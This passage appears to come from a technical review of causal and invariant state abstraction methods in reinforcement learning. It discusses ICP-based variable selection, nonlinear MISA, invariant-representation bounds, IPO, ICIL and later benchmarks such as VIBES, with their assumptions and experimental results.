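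$J_R$ and $J_D$ are worst cases over all observations and actions, including those that never occur in the data, so a low average error in training does not show that they are small. Zhang and colleagues also bound the average one-step prediction error in a new environment by $\delta + 2LW$, where $\delta$ is the worst training error, $L$ limits how quickly the dynamics change with the abstract state, and $W$ is the distance between the two environments' distributions of abstract states. $W$ can be nonzero even when the abstraction is correct, because an agent may visit different states in the new environment.

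ICP's level $\alpha$ limits the chance of including an irrelevant variable, but omitting a relevant one is the more serious mistake. An abstraction may still work well with an extra variable, whereas it may not work at all without a velocity. No choice of $\alpha$ limits the chance of an omission, and dividing $\alpha$ by $n$ makes omissions more likely. The chance of an omission also grows along a causal chain. If each run has an 80% chance of finding the next link, Linear MISA reaches a variable three links from the reward only about half the time.

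After selecting the variables, an analyst can check whether the set is sufficient by testing whether any discarded variable improves predictions of the reward or of the selected variables' next values. If one does, the abstraction is probably missing relevant information.

### A conflict over interventions

The abstraction theorem and the identifiability result for the state variables require different environments. The theorem allows interventions only on variables that are not ancestors of the reward, since changing an ancestor's equation would change the dynamics that all environments are supposed to share. The identifiability result applies, to each ancestor in turn, the conditions of Peters and colleagues for recovering all of a variable's parents. Those conditions require interventions on every variable other than the target, including other ancestors of the reward.

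Zhang and colleagues mention part of this problem in an appendix, where they note that if environments intervene on ancestors, ICP still finds the right variables, but the abstraction no longer satisfies the definition across all environments. They do not discuss what happens to ICP when the environments meet the theorem's restriction, but the answer follows from their assumptions.

Let $S_t$ be the values of the reward's ancestors at time $t$. Suppose the environments differ only in other variables, $S_0$ has the same distribution everywhere, and the same behaviour policy chooses actions from $S_t$ alone. Then:

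1. $S_0$ has the same distribution in every environment, and so does the first action, because it depends only on $S_0$.
2. The reward and $S_1$ depend only on $S_0$, the action and noise that no environment changes, so their distributions are the same everywhere too.
3. The same argument applies at every later step.

The reward's distribution is therefore the same in every environment, so the empty set is invariant and ICP selects no variables. Linear MISA stops after its first run without selecting any. A policy based on this output would treat all states alike, and in CartPole it could not react to a falling pole. More data would not help, because the environments contain no information about the reward's causes.

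The thesis resolves the conflict by separating training from testing. Training environments may include interventions on the reward's ancestors, even though this puts them outside the block MDP family, but test environments may not. Once ICP has found the variables, the agent can learn its policy in environments that belong to the family. Such interventions are practical in a simulator, where an experimenter can temporarily lock a robot's joint, but in a hospital they would require changing how patients' bodies work.

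The thesis also suggests returning the largest invariant set instead of the intersection. This can work if some training environment fixes the value of each irrelevant variable. But the "largest invariant set" cannot mean the largest set that predicts a single target, because current values are never effects of the reward or of the next state. The set of all current variables therefore always passes the invariance test if nothing is hidden and nobody intervenes on the target.

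The test must cover the dynamics of the chosen state variables as well as the reward. A set of state variables passes if the reward and the variables' next values depend on their current values and the action in the same way in every environment. Any set with an irrelevant variable then fails in the environment that fixes that variable, and the largest set that passes consists of the reward's ancestors.

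With this rule, a weak test tends to keep too many variables rather than too few, which is the safer error for a state abstraction. However, an irrelevant variable stays in if no training environment disturbs it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a variable that is constant throughout training. An abstraction that includes it meets the definition in every training environment but fails in a test environment where the variable starts to vary.

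### Different start states and behaviour policies

The argument for an empty output assumes that the ancestors start from the same distribution in every environment and that one policy chose all the actions. If either assumption fails, the data can be informative even if the dynamics stay the same.

The cleaner solution is to vary the starting value of each variable separately. The first transition of every episode can then meet ICP's conditions, because this changes the current values but not the equations for the next values. The drawback raised in the thesis is that each episode gives only one transition in which the variable has the chosen value. A thousand such transitions take a thousand restarts, which is easy in most simulators but difficult with real robots.

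Later transitions can also help, depending on how long the difference between environments lasts. In a random walk such as $x_1' = x_1 + \varepsilon_1$, the difference never fades. But if a variable keeps 90% of its value at each step, a starting difference of 10 shrinks to less than 1 after 22 steps, so in an episode of 1,000 steps the environments look nearly the same most of the time. Because the difference can fade, many short episodes are usually better than a few long ones.

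Different behaviour policies work if the actions affect the reward's ancestors, but they may not reveal everything. Consider a drone whose next position is

$$p' = p + a + w + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the thrust and $w$ is a gust of wind that is independent at each step. If every policy ignores the wind, it acts as ordinary noise, and $\{p, a\}$ is invariant. ICP then omits the wind, even though a good policy would compensate for it.

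Now suppose one policy chooses the thrust at random with variance 1, while another sets $a = -w + u$, where $w$ and $u$ are independent with variance 1. In a regression of $p'$ on $p$ and $a$, the coefficient on the thrust is 1 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second, where strong thrust tends to coincide with an opposing wind. The set $\{p, a\}$ therefore fails, and only $\{p, a, w\}$ passes. It helps to collect data with policies that react to different variables, or to the same variables with different strength.

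The action must be a candidate predictor in every run. If a policy bases its actions on an irrelevant variable and the analyst leaves the action out, that variable appears to cause the next state. As in a bandit, the policies must also choose actions using only recorded variables.

### Data from a replay buffer

Linear MISA uses data from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions labelled by environment. Successive transitions depend on one another, but ICP's usual tests assume independent observations. This matters less if no variables are hidden, because the guarantee depends only on the test of the true set, and the Markov property implies that, given the current state and action, past errors do not help predict the next one.

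A standard test can have the wrong level in two cases. The first is when the recorded state omits something persistent, such as a worn motor. The errors are then correlated over time, and the test rejects the true set too often, as in the time series discussed earlier. The second is when a variable is a random walk, meaning that its next value is its current value plus noise. The estimated coefficient then does not follow the usual distribution, even in a long series. In the three-variable experiment, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both random walks, so the test may have the wrong level when the target is the next value of either one.

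Dependent data also contain less information per record. If the correlation between successive values of a variable is 0.9 and decays geometrically with lag, 10,000 consecutive records determine the variable's mean about as precisely as 526 independent ones. A large replay buffer can therefore still give ICP too little power to find a relevant variable.

Ma and colleagues designed SEEK for dependent data. It uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the variables that resemble the originals but carry no extra information about the outcome. SEEK selects a variable only if it is clearly more useful than its copy. Standard knockoff methods assume independent observations, but SEEK recovers the smallest sufficient set in large samples as long as the dependence between distant time points fades quickly enough, which it does not in a random walk.

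### A separate abstraction for each variable

Even when every state variable matters, each one may depend on only a few of the others. In *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore run ICP on each variable's next value and predict it only from the causes found. The result, which they call a model-invariance abstraction, does not drop a variable merely because the reward does not depend on it.

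The environments are different behaviour policies. Changing the policy never alters the equation for a state variable, so the same environments are valid for every target. This avoids the problem with lasting interventions in Linear MISA, but the algorithm can still miss causes, such as wind that no policy reacts to. It also uses the full level $\alpha$ for each target, so the chance of at least one false cause in the model can be well above $\alpha$.

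The benefit is greatest when data are scarce. In a toy example, three variables take integer values from −10 to 10, and each depends only on its own previous value. A model that treats the state as a whole has to learn from $21^3 = 9{,}261$ combinations for each action, while a model of one variable needs only 21 values. The model that used only each variable's causes quickly reached nearly the correct probability under all three policies. The standard model's estimates varied with the policy until it had much more data.

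The theory assumes that the next values of the state variables are independent of one another given the current state and action, and that the data cover everything a policy could reach. Errors in the separate models add up, so 20 variables with an error of 0.01 each can give a total error of 0.2.

For nonlinear systems, Tomar and colleagues replace ICP with a penalty. They train two neural networks on different samples and penalise differences in the pattern of their predictions for one randomly chosen variable at a time. On simulated robots, the algorithm had a higher average score with the penalty than without it in 11 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small relative to their standard errors. These results are modest evidence for the penalty and provide little evidence about ICP, which this version does not use.

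### Learning the causal graph from one environment

ICP compares environments partly to distinguish causes from effects. In an MDP, the order of events already does this, since the next state cannot affect the current one. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) therefore need only one environment. They prove that a current variable $s^i$ is a direct cause of a next value $s'^j$ if the two are dependent given the action and all the other current variables. The proof assumes faithfulness, a fully observed state, independent transitions and no effects within a single time step.

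Testing each possible arrow in the causal graph separately takes fewer tests than ICP, which tests sets of variables. Wang and colleagues simulated a robot arm with 23 state variables, which gives $23 \times 24 = 552$ possible arrows, counting those from the action. ICP would have to consider up to $2^{24}$ sets, or about 17 million, for each target.

The method trains neural networks to predict each variable's next value with and without a given variable. If leaving that variable out worsens the prediction by more than a chosen threshold, the method adds an arrow from it to the predicted variable. The threshold does not control the error rate the way ICP's level $\alpha$ does. The learned graph was at least 99% accurate in three versions of a simple simulated environment and 90.2% accurate for the robot arm, where about 54 arrows were wrong.

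They then sort the state variables by their relation to the action:

- **Controllable** variables are those that the action affects, directly or indirectly.
- **Action-relevant** variables affect the controllable ones, but the action does not affect them.
- **Action-irrelevant** variables are all the others.

The abstraction of Wang and colleagues drops only the action-irrelevant variables. For a robot in a room with two doors and a clock, it keeps both doors and drops the clock. Linear MISA with a reward for opening door A would ideally keep only what affects door A, and would have to be rerun for a task that involves door B. But if the robot is rewarded only for opening a door at one o'clock, it needs the clock that Wang and colleagues' abstraction dropped.

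*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many tasks involve only a few of the controllable variables. Its method learns the reward function as well as the dynamics, then derives a smaller abstraction for each task. Linear MISA has a similar aim, but this method does not depend on how environments differ. When the model of the MDP is already known, statistical tests may be unnecessary. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) offers a formal method for that case that merges states without statistical data or a learned causal model.

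Learning the graph directly is a better choice than Linear MISA when the state is fully observed and the data cover it well. It needs far fewer tests, and it can find the reward's ancestors even when they behave the same in every environment. However, it needs varied data, because tests cannot detect the effect of a variable that hardly changes or separate the effects of variables that always change together. To collect such data, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to seek out transitions that the current graph predicted badly. With 1.8 million transitions, this raised the accuracy for the robot arm only from 89.1% with random exploration to 90.2%.

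Data from several environments is more useful when a relevant variable is hidden. Suppose a hidden load slows a robot down, and a temperature sensor responds to the load but does not affect the robot's speed. The sensor then helps to predict the next speed even when the other recorded variables are known, so the method of Wang and colleagues wrongly adds an arrow from the sensor to the speed. If only the sensor's response to the load differs between environments, every set that includes the sensor fails the invariance test, while the current speed and the action still form an invariant set. ICP would therefore leave the sensor out, but it might also leave out every other variable, because the environments in this example do not disturb the causes of the speed.

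## Learning an invariant state representation from raw observations

Linear MISA chooses from a list of named state variables, but a robot with a camera starts from pixels. Testing subsets of pixels would not work even with unlimited computing power, because pixels mix the state with everything else in view. Suppose two sensors measure $x_1 = s + b$ and $x_2 = s - b$, where $s$ is the state and $b$ is the background. Either sensor alone gives a distorted reading of $s$, and both together also reveal $b$, so no subset isolates the state. The average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ does isolate it, but for an image the equivalent is an unknown nonlinear function of thousands of pixels.

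The invariance test can also become meaningless. If each environment has its own background colour, any single background pixel identifies the environment an image came from, so it passes the test on its own, just as a variable used to split the data would. ICP returns only the variables shared by every set that passes, and two sets that each contain a different background pixel share none, so it returns the empty set.

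Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, nonlinear MISA, which uses neural networks to learn the state variables instead of selecting them.

### How nonlinear MISA works

The algorithm turns each observation $x$ into two codes, which are short lists of numbers. A shared encoder $\phi$ produces a code for the state, and a separate encoder $\psi_e$ for each environment produces a code for everything else. Each code has its own dynamics model, which predicts the code's next value from its current value and the action. All environments share the dynamics model for the state code, but each has its own model for the second code. A decoder turns the two predictions into a predicted next observation.

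Training minimises

$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H .$$

- **$J_D$ is the squared error in predicting the next observation.** It ensures that the two codes together contain what the decoder needs, but not that any particular piece of information is in the state code.
- **$J_R$ is the squared error in predicting the reward** from the action and the state codes before and after it. This forces the state code to include whatever determines the reward.
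- **$H$ is the entropy of a classifier's output.** The classifier learns to identify the environment from the state code, while the encoder learns to prevent this. $H$ is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability. The background then has to go into the environment-specific code.

The agent repeatedly collects a transition from each environment and updates the environment-specific networks, then the shared ones, then the classifier. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar adversarial method for environments that share their dynamics but differ in background, contrast or brightness.

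The three terms above do not guarantee that the state code contains all the information it needs. In CartPole, it needs the velocities, but $J_R$ does not require them. $J_D$ scores only the combined prediction, so an environment-specific encoder with enough capacity could encode the velocities, or even the whole state, instead. Training a policy on the state code can help keep the velocities in it.

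### Why there is no confidence level

Nonlinear MISA does not test any sets, so ICP's guarantee does not apply to it. The researcher tunes its weights $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$, and neither limits the chance of an error. If the classifier cannot identify the environment, the state code may contain no environment information, or the classifier may be too weak to detect what is there. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which uses a similar classifier to stop robots from relying on visual shortcuts instead of their instructions, notes that making two data sources completely indistinguishable can be very difficult.

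Zhang and colleagues' bound on value error also applies to learned codes, but the bound can be large even when average training errors are low.

The classifier also enforces a different condition from ICP's. Write $E$ for the environment and $R$ for the reward:

$$\text{ICP: } R \perp E \mid X_S, \qquad\qquad \text{classifier: } \phi(X) \perp E .$$

The classifier requires the code to have the same distribution in every environment, a condition ICP does not place on its predictors. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists adversarial methods among those that learn features with a stable relation to the reward, but a classifier that receives only the code does not enforce that relation.

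Replacing the classifier with ICP's condition would not be enough either, because a code that reveals the environment can satisfy that condition trivially, as with the background pixel.

### The 2020 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested nonlinear MISA on simulated control tasks, with two training environments and ten random seeds for each experiment. They report the results as learning curves.

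The first experiment used Cheetah Run, in which a two-legged simulated animal learns to run. The researchers gave the two training environments random background colours and measured each model's prediction error against two new colours. MISA had a lower error than either a single model trained on the pooled data or MISA trained on only one environment. IRM, which looks for a representation on which one predictor is optimal in every environment, started with a much higher error that fell very slowly. The researchers found IRM very sensitive to its settings.

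The imitation learning experiment used an expert trained on the simulator's own measurements of the animal's body. The learner trained on images of the expert from two camera angles, then had to predict the expert's actions from a third. Its error at the new angle grew during training as it overfit to the first two, but much more slowly with MISA than with the single-environment and pooled baselines. The paper doesn't name IRM as a baseline for this experiment.

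The third experiment trained a policy to swing up the pole in CartPole, using state variables instead of images. The researchers added a spurious dimension, a copy of one state variable multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test environment. They also added noise to the original variable, which made the learner more likely to rely on the copy. An agent that had learned to halve the copy would overestimate the variable by 50% at test time. MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the pooled data. It also did better than SAC with an IRM penalty.

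These results show that two environments can be enough to improve on pooling in simple cases. The experiments did not compare MISA with data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, for example by cropping them or changing their colours.

### When environments visit different states

Training against the classifier can remove information that the agent needs. Suppose two environments have different backgrounds, and a cart is on the left 90% of the time in environment A and 10% of the time in environment B. The reward is 1 when the cart is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. A code that records only the cart's side is what the agent needs, but a classifier can use it to identify the environment 90% of the time, so the training objective penalises it.

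The table compares this code with two others, assuming equal amounts of data from A and B. The flipped code uses the background to tell the environments apart and gives "left" in A the same value as "right" in B.

| State code | Classifier entropy (maximum 0.69) | Average squared reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Cart's side | 0.33 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Cart's side, flipped in B | 0.69 | 0.25 |

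The environment-specific codes can still contain the cart's position, so $J_D$ need not get worse. If $\alpha_C$ is more than about 0.68 times $\alpha_R$, both useless codes score better than the correct one. Here, the researcher can at least detect the problem from the reward error. If the missing variable were one such as velocity, which affects only later rewards, the problem might not show up in $J_R$.

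No encoder avoids this problem. If the code has the same distribution in A and B, any predictor based on it must output "right" equally often in both. The correct answer is "right" 10% of the time in A and 90% in B, so the two error rates must add up to at least 80 percentage points.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general lower bound for supervised learning with yes-or-no labels:

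$$\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_Y - d_Z\big)^2 \quad \text{if } d_Y \ge d_Z .$$

The left side is the sum of the error rates in the two environments. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much two distributions differ; $d_Y$ is this distance between the environments' label distributions, and $d_Z$ is the distance between their code distributions. When the code distributions match, $d_Z = 0$ and the bound for the cart is 0.27. This bound is weaker than the direct argument, but it applies to any pair of label distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) likewise concludes that if label distributions differ, aligning the features better increases the joint error.

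In digit-recognition experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained on labelled images from one dataset and used a classifier to align them with unlabelled images from another. Accuracy on the second dataset rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the first kept improving. Without labels from the second dataset, this decline could not have been detected from the training error. With MISA, rewards are available from every training environment, so some of these failures can be detected.

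In reinforcement learning, the policy often visits different states in different environments because it reacts to the background. This is a problem for the classifier, which is safe only if the relevant state has the same distribution in every environment. ICP, however, can identify the reward's causes only if their distribution differs between environments in some way, so data that suit one method can be useless or harmful for the other.

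### Comparing only matching states

*Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by collecting data from matching states. It replays a sequence of actions from one environment in the others. If the dynamics are nearly deterministic and the episodes start from nearly the same state, the environments pass through nearly the same states. One loss pulls the codes of these matched observations together, and another pushes the codes of randomly chosen observations apart so that the encoder cannot give every observation the same code. Replayed sequences made up only 15% of the data.

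They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that has to reach goals specified by images. They trained the agents in three environments, then tested them with new backgrounds, surfaces and objects. All the methods in the table except MISA and DBC build on Skew-Fit, an algorithm for learning to reach such goals. RAD is a form of data augmentation. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced DBC, which trains an encoder to place two observations close together if they lead to similar rewards and future states. The figures are average errors in the new environments, so lower is better.

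| Method | Reach | Door | Push | Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| Skew-Fit with RAD | 0.105 | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| MISA | 0.239 | 0.255 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| DBC | 0.185 | 0.320 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Matched states | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.069 | 0.028 |

MISA did worse than both versions of Skew-Fit on all four tasks, even though it received the true distance to the goal as its reward. Han and colleagues suggest this is because MISA learns an abstraction for one reward function, while every goal defines a new reward function. This makes the tasks a hard test for MISA, but the result is still evidence against using it as a general-purpose method.

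Matching the states was essential because, when the researchers aligned the codes without replaying actions, the agent on the door task mixed up different states and learned poorly even in the training environments. The main limitation is that replaying actions from the same start is easy in a simulator but difficult with patients or on a busy road.

### Keeping the best action or the expert's action the same

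Other methods look for a stable relation between the representation and the action. In invariant policy optimization (IPO), Sonar and colleagues require that one rule for choosing actions from the representation be optimal in every training environment. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) develops a method, ICIL, that has no access to rewards and looks for the causes of an expert's actions.

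| Method | What stays the same across environments | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear MISA | Distribution of the state code, its dynamics and its relation to the reward | Rewards and transitions |
| IPO | Best action given the representation | Rewards |
| ICIL | Expert's action given the state code, plus the code's distribution and dynamics | Recorded expert behaviour |

IPO doesn't need a model of the dynamics. It gives each environment its own policy and acts on the average of these policies. Training updates the policies in turn, changing each one to increase the average policy's reward in its environment. If no such change can increase the reward any further, the average policy is optimal in every environment, given the representation.

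In one test, a controller received 20 numbers that revealed the state and 1,000 distracting ones, whose relation to the state differed between environments. After training in ten environments, IPO had an average cost of 43 in new ones, compared with 69 for ordinary gradient descent and 32 for a controller that observed only the true state.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. An agent trained with IPO on red and green keys earned 0.85 when tested with grey keys, compared with 0.80 under ordinary training. A robot opening doors with much stiffer hinges than in training succeeded 81% of the time with IPO and 78% with ordinary training, but each rate varied by about 13 points between runs.

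In most of these experiments, Sonar and colleagues left the observations unchanged and trained only the policies, because learning a representation brought no significant benefit. Without a learned representation, the optimality requirement alone doesn't make the agent ignore the key's colour. A flexible policy could learn one rule for red keys and another for green ones, be optimal with both and still fail with grey. Any improvement must therefore come from the averaging and the way training proceeds. The researchers leave guarantees for new environments to future work.

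ICIL takes its shared and environment-specific encoders, reconstruction loss and classifier from MISA. It also minimises the mutual information between the two encoders' outputs, which discourages the environment-specific output from duplicating the state. A further term favours actions whose predicted next observation resembles those in the expert's data, because an imitator that drifts into unfamiliar situations has no examples to follow.

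Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on intensive-care records, using it to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. They added artificial features that matched the doctors' decision 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments, but 80% of the time in the test environment. An imitator that learned to do the opposite of such a feature would therefore usually be wrong in the test. ICIL matched 85.5% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 79.4% for the best standard method and between 76.6% and 79.1% for the four methods with an added IRM penalty.

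The shift was artificial, and all three environments came from the same hospital database. ICIL assumes that the relevant state has the same distribution in every environment, which would fail if one hospital's patients were sicker than another's. Its classifier would then penalise a representation for encoding severity, which doctors presumably need to know. ICIL also assumes that the records include everything the expert acted on. Bica and colleagues give no bound on the error in a new environment.

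### Newer benchmarks

Later work has weakened the case for specialised invariance losses. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods that, like DBC, learn distances between observations, across 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC consistently did worst. Plain SAC did well, as did DeepMDP, which adds losses for predicting the reward and the next code. An encoder trained only on the distance loss filtered out less noise than one trained to predict its own next code.

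Adding layer normalisation, a simple change to the network that rescales the numbers in the representation, often mattered more. It raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000 on one noisy task and from 348 to 776 on another. Luo and colleagues also found that greyscale video backgrounds, which many earlier papers used as distractions, were not much harder than plain ones. Good results with greyscale backgrounds are therefore weak evidence that a method has learned to ignore irrelevant features.

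The Distracting Control Suite is a harder test that varies background, colour and camera position. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, used it to test VIBES, a method that needs no environment labels. VIBES also has an adversary, but its role is opposite to that of MISA's classifier. The VIBES adversary predicts the next code from the full history of observations and actions, while the dynamics model uses only the current code and action. If the adversary predicts better, the code is missing something useful, and the loss pushes the encoder to keep it. This addresses the gap in MISA's objective that could leave velocities out of the state code. Only the code's limited capacity pushes the encoder to discard distractions.

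The table gives average scores over six tasks with backgrounds that did not appear in training.

| Method | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Predicts rewards and next codes, with an adversary | 701 |
| VIBES without its adversary | Predicts rewards and next codes | 606 |
| HRSSM | Related to bisimulation | 599 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | Data augmentation | 343 |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstructs the observations | 277 |
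| SAC with RAD | Data augmentation | 270 |
| DBC | Learns distances between observations | 68 |

VIBES clearly beat the data augmentation methods, although Freed and colleagues took the scores for those methods from earlier papers. VIBES kept most of its lead without the adversary, so predicting rewards and next codes accounts for much of the benefit. The comparison did not include MISA, IPO or ICIL.

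The results provide little evidence about domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's appearance or physics at random during training. The benchmark itself varies the appearance, and the effect of that variation was not tested separately. Sonar and colleagues regard domain randomisation as complementary to invariance, since it can generate the training environments that a method such as IPO needs.

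An agent can also do well without an invariant code. Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on two robot-arm tasks set against 88 indoor scenes, and looked at which observations had similar codes. On a cube-lifting task, 41% of an observation's nearest neighbours under DreamerV3 shared its background, compared with 8% under VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 still scored 607 and VIBES 562, a difference that was not statistically significant. DreamerV3 used about three times as many parameters, so ignoring the background may save capacity even when it doesn't improve the score.

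A distraction that moves together with the relevant state is harder to remove than a random background. According to *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026), several existing methods can treat such a feature as useful because they learn from recorded behaviour alone. The paper's method instead changes the agent's actions experimentally and checks which observed variables respond. This separates the variables the agent can control from those that only correlate with them. However, a variable the agent cannot control, such as the position of a goal, may still matter for the reward.
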